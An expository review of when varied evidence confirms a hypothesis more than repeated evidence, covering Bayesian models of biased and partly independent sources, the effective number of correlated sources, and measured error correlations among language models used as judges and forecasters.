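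Their main example is abstract but fits a medical case. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Two antibodies are each present in 33% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it, and they are independent given whether the patient has the disease. A laboratory has a 75% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, there is a 33% chance that it always reports finding the antibody and a 67% chance that it never does.

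In the formulas below, p is the probability of a consequence if the hypothesis is true (0.33), and q is its probability if the hypothesis is false (0.01). The letter b stands for (1 − r)a, the probability that a source is biased towards positive reports, which is about 0.08 here. The last two columns show the effect of two positive reports.

| Where the two reports come from | Joint likelihood ratio | In the example | Probability of disease |
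|---|---|---|---|
| Same antibody, same laboratory | (pr + b) / (qr + b) | 3.7 | 0.79 |
| Same antibody, different laboratories | [p(r² + 2rb) + b²] / [q(r² + 2rb) + b²] | 17.1 | 0.94 |
| Different antibodies, same laboratory | (p²r + b) / (q²r + b) | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Different antibodies, different laboratories | [(pr + b) / (qr + b)]² | 13.4 | 0.93 |

One positive report raises the probability of disease from 0.5 to 0.79. The probability stays at 0.79 if the same laboratory repeats the test for the same antibody, but falls to 0.67 if the laboratory tests for the other antibody and finds that too. In the second case, a positive report about a new consequence of the hypothesis makes the hypothesis less probable.

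The fall occurs because the positive reports make it more likely that the laboratory is biased towards reporting positives. The first report had a probability of only 0.21, and it raised the probability of bias from 0.08 to 0.39. It also raised the probability of disease, but a person with the disease has only a one-in-three chance of having the second antibody, so the probability that this patient has it is just 0.26 before the second test. When the laboratory reports that antibody too, bias is the more likely explanation, and its probability rises to 0.67.

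Changing the laboratory always helps in this model, whether or not the antibody changes. Changing both is always better than changing neither. The thesis does not apply when one pair of reports has more varied sources and the other has more varied consequences. It fails only when the two pairs have the same arrangement of sources but different numbers of consequences. In the example it also fails with separate laboratories, where testing the same antibody twice gives 0.94 and testing both antibodies gives 0.93.

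The failures depend on the consequence's sensitivity, which is p, and its specificity, which is 1 − q, the probability that the consequence is absent when the hypothesis is false. Claveau and Grenier prove that, with one shared source, testing two consequences is better exactly when

rpq + b(p + q − 1) > 0

This always holds if sensitivity is at least as high as specificity, because p + q − 1 is then zero or positive. In the table's formulas for one laboratory, moving from one consequence to two reduces the numerator by rp(1 − p) and the denominator by rq(1 − q). When p + q − 1 is zero or positive, the numerator falls by no more than the denominator, so a ratio above 1 rises.

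The opposite case is clearest when a consequence never occurs unless the hypothesis is true, so that q is zero. One genuine observation of the consequence would then prove the hypothesis, and the only doubt is whether the observation is genuine. Two positive reports about the same consequence are genuine if that consequence occurred and the source works. For reports about different consequences both to be genuine, a second and possibly rare event must also have occurred, so bias is a more plausible explanation when one source reports two different consequences than when it reports the same one twice.

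Consequences of this kind are common. Claveau and Grenier cite a review of medical screening tests in which specificity exceeded sensitivity more often than the reverse. Higher specificity makes a failure possible but does not guarantee one. Across all admissible combinations of p, q, r and a, testing only one consequence is better in 28% of cases when the reports share a source and in 18% when the sources are separate. These shares are not probabilities, because there is no evidence that every combination is equally common in practice.

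Restricting the thesis to trustworthy sources, as Claveau suggested in 2013, does not save it, because the laboratory in the example is 75% likely to be reliable and its first report is substantial evidence. With a shared source, the thesis fails for some values of p and q whatever the values of r and a. But if the source is very unlikely to have a positive bias, the thesis fails only for a consequence that almost never occurs when the hypothesis is false. If positive bias were impossible, testing two consequences would always be better.

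### Partly independent sources

Most sources fall somewhere between being fully independent and being effectively the same source. Two research teams may use the same apparatus, for example, or one team may use two kinds of apparatus. Claveau proposes a degree of independence δ for such cases, which runs from 0 for one shared source to 1 for full independence. If each source has probability x of being in some state, such as being reliable, then both are in that state with probability x^(1+δ), which equals x when δ = 0 and x² when δ = 1. Each source's individual probabilities are supposed to stay fixed as δ changes.

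On this scale, fully independent sources always give stronger evidence than fully dependent ones, but between these extremes, more independence does not always strengthen the evidence. If unreliable sources usually give positive reports, making fully dependent sources slightly more independent can weaken the evidence, so that two positive reports support the hypothesis less than one does. If unreliable sources usually give negative reports, the evidence can be strongest just short of full independence. In Claveau's original model, this happens only if each source has less than an 18% chance of being reliable.

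Claveau and Grenier find such reversals at every level of reliability when the consequences are separate. They also vary how independent the *consequences* are, using a similar scale. A small increase in that independence fails to strengthen the evidence in between 25% and 30% of the combinations they consider. They obtain these results from numerical searches rather than proofs.

Landes objects that the scale is inconsistent because Claveau's rule can give negative probabilities. Suppose each source has a 2.5% chance of being reliable and 90% of unreliable sources are biased towards positive reports. At δ = 0.2, the rule gives a probability of about −0.03% that the first source is reliable and the second has a positive bias.

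The rule has a different problem when sources have only two states, such as reliable and random, because it can change how reliable each source is. A source with a 20% chance of being reliable at both ends of the scale has an 18.7% chance in the middle, so other things are no longer equal. Claveau and Grenier's scale for consequences has the same defect. A consequence's sensitivity can fall from 33% at either end to 32% halfway along. Their figures of 25% to 30% therefore combine the effect of variety with that of slightly altering the consequences. The results for the four structures are unaffected, because the rule is correct at both ends.

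Landes's objection does not rule out every reversal. Suppose each source has a 5% chance of being reliable, a 76% chance of a positive bias and a 19% chance of a negative bias. At δ = 0.1 all the probabilities are valid, yet two positive reports have a joint ratio of 1.056, compared with 1.066 for one. This happens because the sources depend on each other in an odd way. If one source is reliable and the other is not, the unreliable one is almost five times as likely to have a negative bias as a positive one, although positive bias is four times as common overall. A positive report from one source is therefore a reason to distrust the other. Sources could be related in this way, but few people would call them slightly more independent than a single source.

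Landes proposes a simpler scale that mixes the two extremes. At degree λ, the probabilities are the same as if the sources had a chance λ of being fully independent and a chance 1 − λ of being one source. Let S and S′ be the probabilities of two positive reports from one source if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and let I and I′ be the same probabilities for independent sources. Then

joint likelihood ratio = [(1 − λ)S + λI] / [(1 − λ)S′ + λI′]

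As λ increases, this fraction moves from S/S′ to I/I′ without reversing. If full independence is better than full dependence, every increase in independence helps, and the thesis holds at all degrees of independence in Claveau's original model. But the gains are uneven. In the example with fixed bias, the ratio rises from 2.25 to only 2.64 at λ = 0.5, and it is still only 3.91 at λ = 0.9. A 10% chance that two apparently separate sources are really one thus removes much of the second source's benefit.

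The new scale does not remove the failures that already appear when the two extremes are compared. If one randomising instrument gives stronger evidence than two, every step towards independence weakens the evidence. Landes accepts that the thesis is not vindicated and concludes only that degrees of independence have not yet been shown to create further problems for it. The analysis covers just two reports, and other scales are possible.

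### Sources that make different kinds of error

In all these models a reliable source never makes a mistake and an unreliable one conveys nothing about the truth. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2021) drops both assumptions. In its model, reliable sources make random errors, and unreliable sources lean towards positive reports but still respond somewhat to the truth, as a trial might if its sponsor wanted a favourable result.

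Let t and f be the rates at which a reliable source gives true and false positives, and let T and F be the corresponding rates for a biased source, both of which are higher. Two positive reports from the same source are stronger than two from separate sources exactly when

T/F > t/f

The thesis therefore fails only if a positive report from a *biased* source is better evidence than one from a reliable source. How likely the sources are to be biased does not affect which option is better.

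The association factors explain the condition. When two reports share a source, either both come from a reliable source or both come from a biased one, so positive reports coincide more often. This effect is larger when reliable and biased sources differ more in how often they give positive reports. Sharing a source therefore helps if bias increases true positives by a larger factor than false positives (T/t > F/f), which is the same condition in another form.

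In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, a short summary of this work, Osimani and Landes give the example of a medical study with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose that a sponsored study always gives a positive report when the drug works. Repeating the study with the same source is then better only if the sponsored study's false-positive rate is below 0.05/0.8, or 6.25%. (The summary swaps the two error rates in its calculation and arrives at 21%.)

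Even then, using the same source twice has only a tiny advantage. If half of all sources are biased and the biased ones have a false-positive rate of 6%, two positive reports have a joint ratio of 269 from the same source and 268 from separate ones. If the false-positive rate is 30%, separate sources confirm more, with a ratio of 26.4 compared with 17.7 from the same source. This fits Osimani and Landes's conclusion that the thesis holds in most realistic cases, where biased sources are very biased.

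They also object that in Bovens and Hartmann's model, a long run of identical results never counts as too good to be true. With r and a at 0.2, ten positive readings from one instrument have a joint ratio of about 2.4 million, compared with 3,300 for ten separate instruments. In this model, a working instrument never errs and a broken one has no steady bias that could produce the run, so the run can't make a fault the more likely explanation, whereas in the shared-failure model it can.

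Someone who cannot settle on exact probabilities might give a hypothesis an imprecise probability, such as a range from 0.1 to 0.4. Landes and Destercke (2025), in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, show that the thesis then splits into the claim that varied evidence confirms the hypothesis more and the claim that it reduces uncertainty more.

Even a single report can raise a range of probabilities without narrowing it. A positive report with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move the range from 0.1–0.4 to about 0.31–0.73, which is higher but also wider. Landes and Destercke find that both claims about varied evidence have exceptions, and that the exceptions occur under different conditions and for different reasons. The distinction between raising and narrowing disappears with exact probabilities, because there is no range to narrow.

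### Choosing the next test

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is a useful rule of thumb, because more variety strengthens the evidence in most of the combinations they examine. But the share of combinations in which variety helps is a poor guide to any particular case. The models support more specific advice, which depends on how a source is likely to fail.

If a faulty instrument would give the same reading every time, a second reading is less useful than a report from a separate source, even a much less reliable one. In the example with fixed bias, a second reading leaves the odds unchanged, while a positive report from a new source with a 5% chance of being reliable multiplies them by about 1.26. If a fault would produce erratic readings, repeating the measurement is a good check. In the randomiser example, a second positive reading multiplies the odds by 3.2, and a new instrument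 would need about a 31% chance of being reliable to match it. Someone who does not know which kind of fault to expect can repeat an easy measurement a few times to check for noise, then change the instrument to check for bias.

Changing the consequence needs more care than changing the source. When a consequence is rare but would be strong evidence if it occurred, it may be better to check the first observation with a separate source before looking for another consequence. If only a new consequence is left to test, using a new source as well protects against the suspicion that lowered the probability of disease in the antibody example.

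The thesis also leaves out something that matters to anyone planning a test. It compares sets of positive reports, whereas an experimenter has to choose a test before knowing the result. In the antibody example, one positive report has already raised the probability of disease to 0.79, and the second test could have the following effects:

| Second test | Probability of disease if positive | Probability of disease if negative |
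|---|---|---|
| Same antibody, same laboratory | 0.79 | Cannot happen |
| Same antibody, different laboratory | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Different antibody, same laboratory | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Different antibody, different laboratory | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Repeating the same test in the same laboratory provides no new information, because the result is certain in advance. Testing for the other antibody in that laboratory is worthwhile, even though a positive result would lower the probability of disease. A negative result would raise that probability to 0.96, because it would show that the laboratory does not always give positive reports and that its first finding was genuine.

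## The effective number of independent sources

Most of the sources so far have given yes-or-no reports, but many give numbers, such as a temperature or the size of a drug's effect. Suppose k sources estimate the same quantity, and each estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors average zero, each has variance σ² (its average squared size), and any two have correlation ρ.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. There are k(k − 1) such pairs, each with covariance ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by k, which divides its variance by k²:

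variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Five sources with ρ = 0.5 are therefore worth 5/3, or about 1.67, independent ones.

| Error correlation | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
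| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When ρ is positive, the effective number of sources cannot exceed 1/ρ. Each error behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks the private parts but not the shared part, so the variance of the average never falls below ρσ², the variance that 1/ρ independent sources would give. With ρ at 0.5, the second source adds 0.33 to the effective number, the fifth adds 0.07 and the tenth adds 0.02.

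If ρ is negative, the errors tend to cancel and the effective number exceeds k. For example, two sources whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are as informative as four independent ones.

### From household surveys to expert opinion

The formula is familiar from survey sampling. Interviewers often visit several households in the same village to save on travel, but neighbours tend to resemble one another, so each extra interview there adds less information than one elsewhere. According to a UN Statistics Division handbook, Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965. The design effect is the variance of an estimate under the actual survey design, divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size.

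*Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish et al., 1975) uses the variance of a sum to relate the design effect to the average correlation ρ within a group of n people. The design effect is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 20 households per village and a correlation of only 0.05, it is 1.95, so 2,000 interviews are about as precise as 1,026 independent ones. Kish first proposed his formula on intuitive grounds, and *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) later used a statistical model to derive a version for weighted samples.

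Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, applied the idea to sources that inform a decision. As Broomell and Budescu (2009) explain in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Clemen and Winkler calculated how uncertain a decision maker remains after consulting several equally correlated experts. They then solved for the number of independent experts who would leave the same uncertainty, which gives the formula above.

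Clemen and Winkler describe the upper limits as "remarkably low" and show that the value of each added source can fall quickly. Even unlimited sources can be worth much less than knowing the truth. For example, suppose a decision maker's loss is proportional to the squared error of the estimate, and ρ is 0.5. One source leaves an expected loss of 1, two leave 0.75, and no number of sources brings it below 0.5, so the second source provides half of the reduction possible after the first.

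This formula has the same form as an earlier one by Robin Hogarth, which predicts how closely a group's average opinion will track the truth, and Broomell and Budescu consider the two essentially equivalent. But Hogarth's uses the correlation between the experts' *opinions*, while Clemen and Winkler's uses the correlation between their *errors*. These can differ greatly, because accurate experts tend to agree even when their errors are unrelated. If experts make independent errors whose variance equals that of the quantity they are estimating, their opinions have a correlation of 0.5. Using that figure in Clemen and Winkler's formula would cap the effective number of experts at two, even though the average opinion approaches the truth as more such experts are added.

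### Unequal sources

Sources usually differ in accuracy, and some pairs have more in common than others. The general formula uses the covariance matrix V, a table with each source's error variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. If the sources are unbiased, the weighted average with the smallest variance has

weight of source i = (sum of row i of V⁻¹) / (sum of all entries of V⁻¹)

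variance of the weighted average = 1 / (sum of all entries of V⁻¹)

where V⁻¹ is the inverse of V. Physicists call the result the best linear unbiased estimate, and Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, traces it to the 1930s. Economists usually credit Bates and Granger, who worked it out for pairs of forecasts in 1969. Newbold and Granger extended it to larger groups in 1974, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022).

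To turn this variance into an effective number, we have to choose a unit, because "one source" is ambiguous when sources differ. If the unit is a source with variance v, the effective number is v times the sum of all entries of V⁻¹. With equal variances and correlations, this reduces to the basic formula.

Suppose three of five equally accurate studies share a dataset and their errors have pairwise correlations of 0.8, while the other two studies are independent of them and of each other. The three are worth 3/2.6, or 1.15, independent studies, and the other two bring the total to 3.15. Reaching that total requires giving each independent study about 32% of the weight and each of the other three about 12%. A plain average of the five is worth only 2.55, the basic formula's result for the average correlation of 0.24.

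The basic formula can thus describe a plain average even when correlations differ. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) uses this kind of equal-correlation representation to explain why adding more professional economic forecasters to an average brings rapidly diminishing gains.

### Why a noisy source can deserve a negative weight

For two sources with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the weight of source 2 is

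w₂ = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² − 2ρσ₁σ₂ + σ₂²)

If source 2 is noisier, this is negative when ρ > σ₁/σ₂. The table uses σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2, and gives the effective number in units of the better source.

| Error correlation | Weight of noisier source | Variance of best combination | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
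| 0.99 | −0.94 | 0.08 | 13.1 |

For example, suppose two thermometers are standing in the sun. Both tend to err in the same direction, but the second tends to err by more. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the second's error is on average 1.6 times the first's. If the first reads 21°C and the second reads 22.5°C, the gap suggests that the sun has heated both. The best estimate is (4/3) × 21 − (1/3) × 22.5, or 20.5°C, which is lower than either reading because the second thermometer helps gauge the first one's error.

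A weight can be negative only if the shared error affects one source more than the other. If the shared error affects both sources equally and their other errors are independent, the covariance equals the variance of the shared error. That variance can't exceed the variance of either source, so neither weight is negative.

In the last row of the table, two sources are worth 13. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) shows that Clemen and Winkler's formula gives bizarre results like this as the covariance matrix gets close to having no inverse. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on knowing the correlation almost exactly. If someone uses the weights for a correlation of 0.99 and the true correlation is 0.8, the variance is 1.47 instead of 0.08, which is worse than ignoring the second source. For the same reason, Lista warns that assuming a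 correlation of 1 is not always cautious. The cautious assumption in this example is a correlation of 0.5, at which the second source adds nothing.

Forecasters often forbid negative weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that this has the same effect as shrinking some entries of the covariance matrix. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the rule gives the second source a weight of zero. The source would get the same weight without the rule if its variance were 2.8 instead of 4 and the covariance 1 instead of 1.6.

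### Different questions, different numbers

The effective number depends on what we are estimating. The UN handbook notes that the design effect differs between estimates from the same survey. Shared error can even make an estimate more precise. If one thermometer measures a room before and after the heating comes on, an error common to both readings cancels out of the difference. When the errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5, the difference has half the variance it would have if they were independent.

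Some measures of effective number do not describe the precision of an average at all. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models classify pairs of sentences and found an average error correlation of 0.391. The variance formula gives 9/4.128, or 2.2. Another common measure, the participation ratio, uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. These are the variances of k uncorrelated combinations of the errors, after each source's errors have been rescaled to have variance 1. As Li, Yu and Li (2026) show in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*,

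participation ratio = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues) = k / [1 + (k − 1) × mean squared correlation]

If every pair had a correlation of 0.391, this would be 4.0, nearly twice the other figure.

In that case, one eigenvalue is 4.13 and belongs to the combination in which all nine errors rise and fall together. The other eight are 0.61 each and belong to differences between the sources. The participation ratio of 4.0 describes how varied the models' mistakes are, by measuring how evenly the errors spread over all nine combinations. Del Giudice (2020), a tutorial on such measures, describes them as giving an equivalent number of uncorrelated dimensions. But differences between the sources cancel in a plain average, so only the common combination affects its precision, and averaging the nine models is equivalent to averaging 2.2 independent ones.

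Kohli also divides the number of sources by the largest eigenvalue. When the correlations are equal, this is identical to the variance formula. For the nine models, it gives 2.16.

The two kinds of measure can rank groups differently. Li and colleagues construct a case that amounts to comparing two groups of four equally accurate sources. One group has two independent sources and a copy of each, and in the other, every pair of sources has a correlation of 0.5.

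| Group of four | Variance formula | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources and a copy of each | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Every pair correlated at 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The second group has more varied errors but a less accurate average. Squaring the correlations also discards their signs, so the participation ratio can never exceed k, even when errors cancel. Estimates of the participation ratio depend on the amount of data too, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*.

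### The link to the likelihood ratio

For normally distributed signals, the effective number also says how strongly agreeing sources support a hypothesis. Suppose each signal has mean μ₁ if the hypothesis is true and μ₀ if it is false, and that the variance σ² and the correlation ρ are the same either way. Let m be the midpoint between the two means. For one signal with value x, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

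log LR(x) = [(x − μ₀)² − (x − μ₁)²] / 2σ² = (μ₁ − μ₀)(x − m) / σ²

For k signals, the entries of V⁻¹ take the place of 1/σ², and the same algebra gives

joint log LR = (μ₁ − μ₀) × [r₁(x₁ − m) + … + rₖ(xₖ − m)]

where rᵢ is the sum of row i of V⁻¹. Every row of V adds up to σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ], so every row of V⁻¹ adds up to 1 divided by that amount. If all the signals have the same value x, then

joint log LR = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] × (μ₁ − μ₀)(x − m) / σ² = effective number × log LR(x)

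which completes the proof. If the values differ, the result still holds with their average in place of x.

The joint likelihood ratio is therefore the single ratio raised to the power of the effective number. Five matching signals that each have a ratio of 4, with ρ at 0.5, have a joint ratio of 4^1.67, or about 10, compared with 1,024 if they were independent. They raise a prior of 0.2 to 0.72. Adding more matching signals can't raise the probability above 0.8, which is what two independent signals would give.

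### Why yes-or-no reports are different

The proof relies on the signals being normal, because the means, variances and pairwise correlations of normal signals determine the probability of every combination of values. For yes-or-no reports, pairwise correlations do not determine how often *all* the sources agree.

The earlier example of five studies with a 10% chance of a shared fault shows how inaccurate the formula can be. The correlation between two reports is 0.02 if the hypothesis is true and 0.29 if it is false, so there is no single ρ to use. The table uses 0.29 because the formula discounts more when the correlation is larger, which makes it less likely to overstate the support. The last column gives the number of independent reports, each as strong as a single report here (a likelihood ratio of 2.9), that would provide the same support as the actual reports.

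| Positive reports | Effective number from the formula | Number that matches the actual support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |

The formula is nearly right for two reports, but the error grows with each additional report. For any positive correlation below 1, the effective number rises with k, so the formula cannot represent a case in which more agreement lowers confidence. A pairwise correlation does not account for unanimity being evidence of the fault.

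In Kohli's data on nine models, the effective number of independent models depends on how it is calculated. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At their average error rate of 32%, about 2.6 independent models would all be wrong that often. All nine were right on 290 items, which corresponds to about 3.2 independent models. The variance formula gives 2.2.

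### Shared bias and correlated random error

The formula also assumes that errors average zero. Suppose five thermometers each read one degree too high on average, with independent random errors of variance 1. A single reading has an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. Averaging all five reduces this only to 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, so they are worth 2/1.2, or 1.67, independent thermometers.

But someone who compared the five thermometers' past readings with the true temperature and calculated the correlation between their errors in the usual way would get zero. The calculation first subtracts each thermometer's average error, which removes the bias. The formula would then give an effective number of five.

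To account for the bias, we must include our uncertainty about it in the error variance. If we know only that the thermometers share some bias, equally likely to be high or low and with variance 1, then half of each error's variance is shared, so ρ is 0.5 and the formula correctly gives 1.67. A shared error that changes from one occasion to the next, such as the effect of the weather, needs no special treatment because it already shows up in the measured correlation.

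If we know the size of the bias, we can subtract it, and the five thermometers count as five independent sources. If we know only its likely direction, as with drug trials whose sponsors want a favourable result, we need to shift the estimate as well as widen the uncertainty, and using the effective number only widens the uncertainty. Li and colleagues separate bias from variance by writing the squared error of a group's average as its squared average bias plus the remaining variance. For their 32 language models, the bias term accounted for 0.1% to 11% of the total, depending on the task.

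Comparing the sources does not reveal either kind of shared error, because an error common to all of them shifts all the estimates by the same amount. With five sources and ρ at 0.5, the scatter among the estimates reflects only the half of the variance that the sources do not share. An analyst who takes that scatter as the full error variance and divides it by five will calculate the variance of the average as 0.1σ² instead of 0.6σ².

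## Measuring dependence among real sources

The formulas for the effective number of sources take the error correlation as given. Estimating it requires comparing the sources' reports with the truth on a set of cases, because a high rate of agreement can come from either accuracy or shared errors.

Estimating the correlation precisely also takes many cases. If two sources' errors have a measured correlation of 0.4 over 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.05 to 0.72, assuming normal errors. If every pair among five sources had the same correlation, somewhere in that range, the five could be equivalent to as few as 1.3 independent sources or to more than five. With 200 cases, the interval is about 0.28 to 0.51, and the five are equivalent to between 1.6 and 2.4 independent sources.

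Researchers often judge sources against a stand-in for the truth, such as an answer key, and mistakes in it can make independent sources look correlated. Suppose that sources answer yes-or-no questions independently and are right 90% of the time, but the key is wrong on 5% of the questions. On those questions, the 90% of answers that are right count as errors. The measured correlation between two sources is then 0.25, which would cap the effective number of sources at four. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 language models all missed the same 160 questions on a test of more than 12,000, and that some of the strongest agreement among the models came from faults in the test.

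If the answers used as ground truth come from the sources themselves, the sources' shared mistakes count as correct, and the measurement misses them. For this reason, Kohli avoided a newer benchmark whose answers came partly from models like the ones being tested.

### Nine models and a hundred people

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In place of a known correct answer, Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people. The 1,000 items came equally from those with low, medium and high disagreement among the people. Two other tests also used 100 human labels per item, and a fourth, on choosing the better of two answers, had a fixed answer key.

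| Task | Effective number of models | Best single model | Majority of nine | Prediction for independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

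The predictions come from a simulation that draws each model's vote separately, using that model's measured error rates. In the first test, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. The simulation predicted 99.99%. The odds that a unanimous answer was right were 10 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 for a typical single model's answer and 10,000 to 1 for nine independent models in agreement.

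Choosing models from different developers made their errors only slightly less correlated. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same items. Rewording the question changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

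For comparison, Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would have effective numbers of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 on the three tests with human labels. The formula for equal correlations then gives correlations of only 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random from the pool for each item, and scored them against the majority of the same pool. This method counts a mistake that most people make as the truth, so people may look more independent than they are.

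Kohli also tried three other ways of combining the votes to recover the lost accuracy. The first estimates each model's error rates from the pattern of votes alone, and the second gives more weight to models that have been right more often. Across the four tests, neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent models. The third uses the correlations to set the weights. It closed 21% of the gap on one test but did worse than a simple majority on another. One might expect this, because such weights depend on knowing the correlations precisely.

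The evidence indicates that these three weighting methods can't make up for the missing independence, but it doesn't support Kohli's broader conclusion that no weighting scheme can. On 949 of the 1,000 items in the first test, at least one model was right, so a method that could identify which model to trust on each item would score far above 72%.

### Shared mistakes across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers many more models, using published results from two leaderboards. One had 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the other had 349 models answering 12,032. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% on the second,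 where it would give 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Comparing models' errors can therefore reveal undisclosed dependence.

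These percentages do not convert into an effective number, because they leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question. Comparing them with random choice can also overstate dependence. If one of three wrong answers attracts 70% of those who err, and the other two attract 15% each, two independent sources that both err will choose the same wrong answer 54% of the time.

A model that grades another model's answers marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. As a result, Kim and colleagues found, graders overrated models less accurate than themselves.

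Forecasting errors are even more strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research, and correlations from different sets of questions are hard to compare. An event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong, so a set with many such events will produce higher correlations.

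### Estimates that miss in the same direction

Numerical answers show whether a source erred high or low, not just that it erred. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in powers of ten.

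Each error has two parts, the model's average error on that question and the random departure of one answer from that average. The departures were essentially uncorrelated, so repeated answers to one question behaved like independent draws around a wrong value. The model's average error accounted for about 91% of the variance, and 30 answers from one model were therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Averaging them reduced the typical error by 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question as well as independent, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

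Using different models helped somewhat. Single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, so even 30 different models would be worth only 1.65 independent ones. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error on average than teams of just one of the five, but no mixture did significantly better than a team of the most accurate model.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This tendency explained only about 17% of the variance in the question-level errors, and different models' errors remained strongly correlated after Fortuna and Bertalanič corrected for it. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the models' common error either, since leaving out the 5.5% of questions flagged by an audit changed that error by only about 5%. The models may have learned the same misinformation, or the questions may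 be misleading, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

Letting the models see one another's answers and revise their own over two rounds reduced the spread within teams of five by 93% but barely changed the question-level error. The study tested only small and medium-sized models with extended reasoning switched off, so these figures may not hold for the strongest current systems.

### Item difficulty and the choice of baseline

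Sources can also fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are hard, and two models each make mistakes on 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, independently within each group. Both are wrong on 13% of all questions, compared with the 9% expected from two independent sources with the same overall error rate of 30%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.19 across all questions, even though the correlation is zero within each group.

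Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this can matter. They reanalysed the two leaderboards with a standard model from educational testing, in which

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The cumulative normal distribution function Φ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues then looked for correlation in what the equation did not predict. When they let difficulty vary between items, much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

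The result also depended on which other models were in the sample. OpenAI's models appeared almost unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but correlated when models from other companies were included. The equation estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample makes the same mistake, the equation rates the question as hard, and the shared mistake no longer looks like dependence. Adding models from other companies that answer correctly lowers the estimated difficulty, so the shared mistake does look like dependence.

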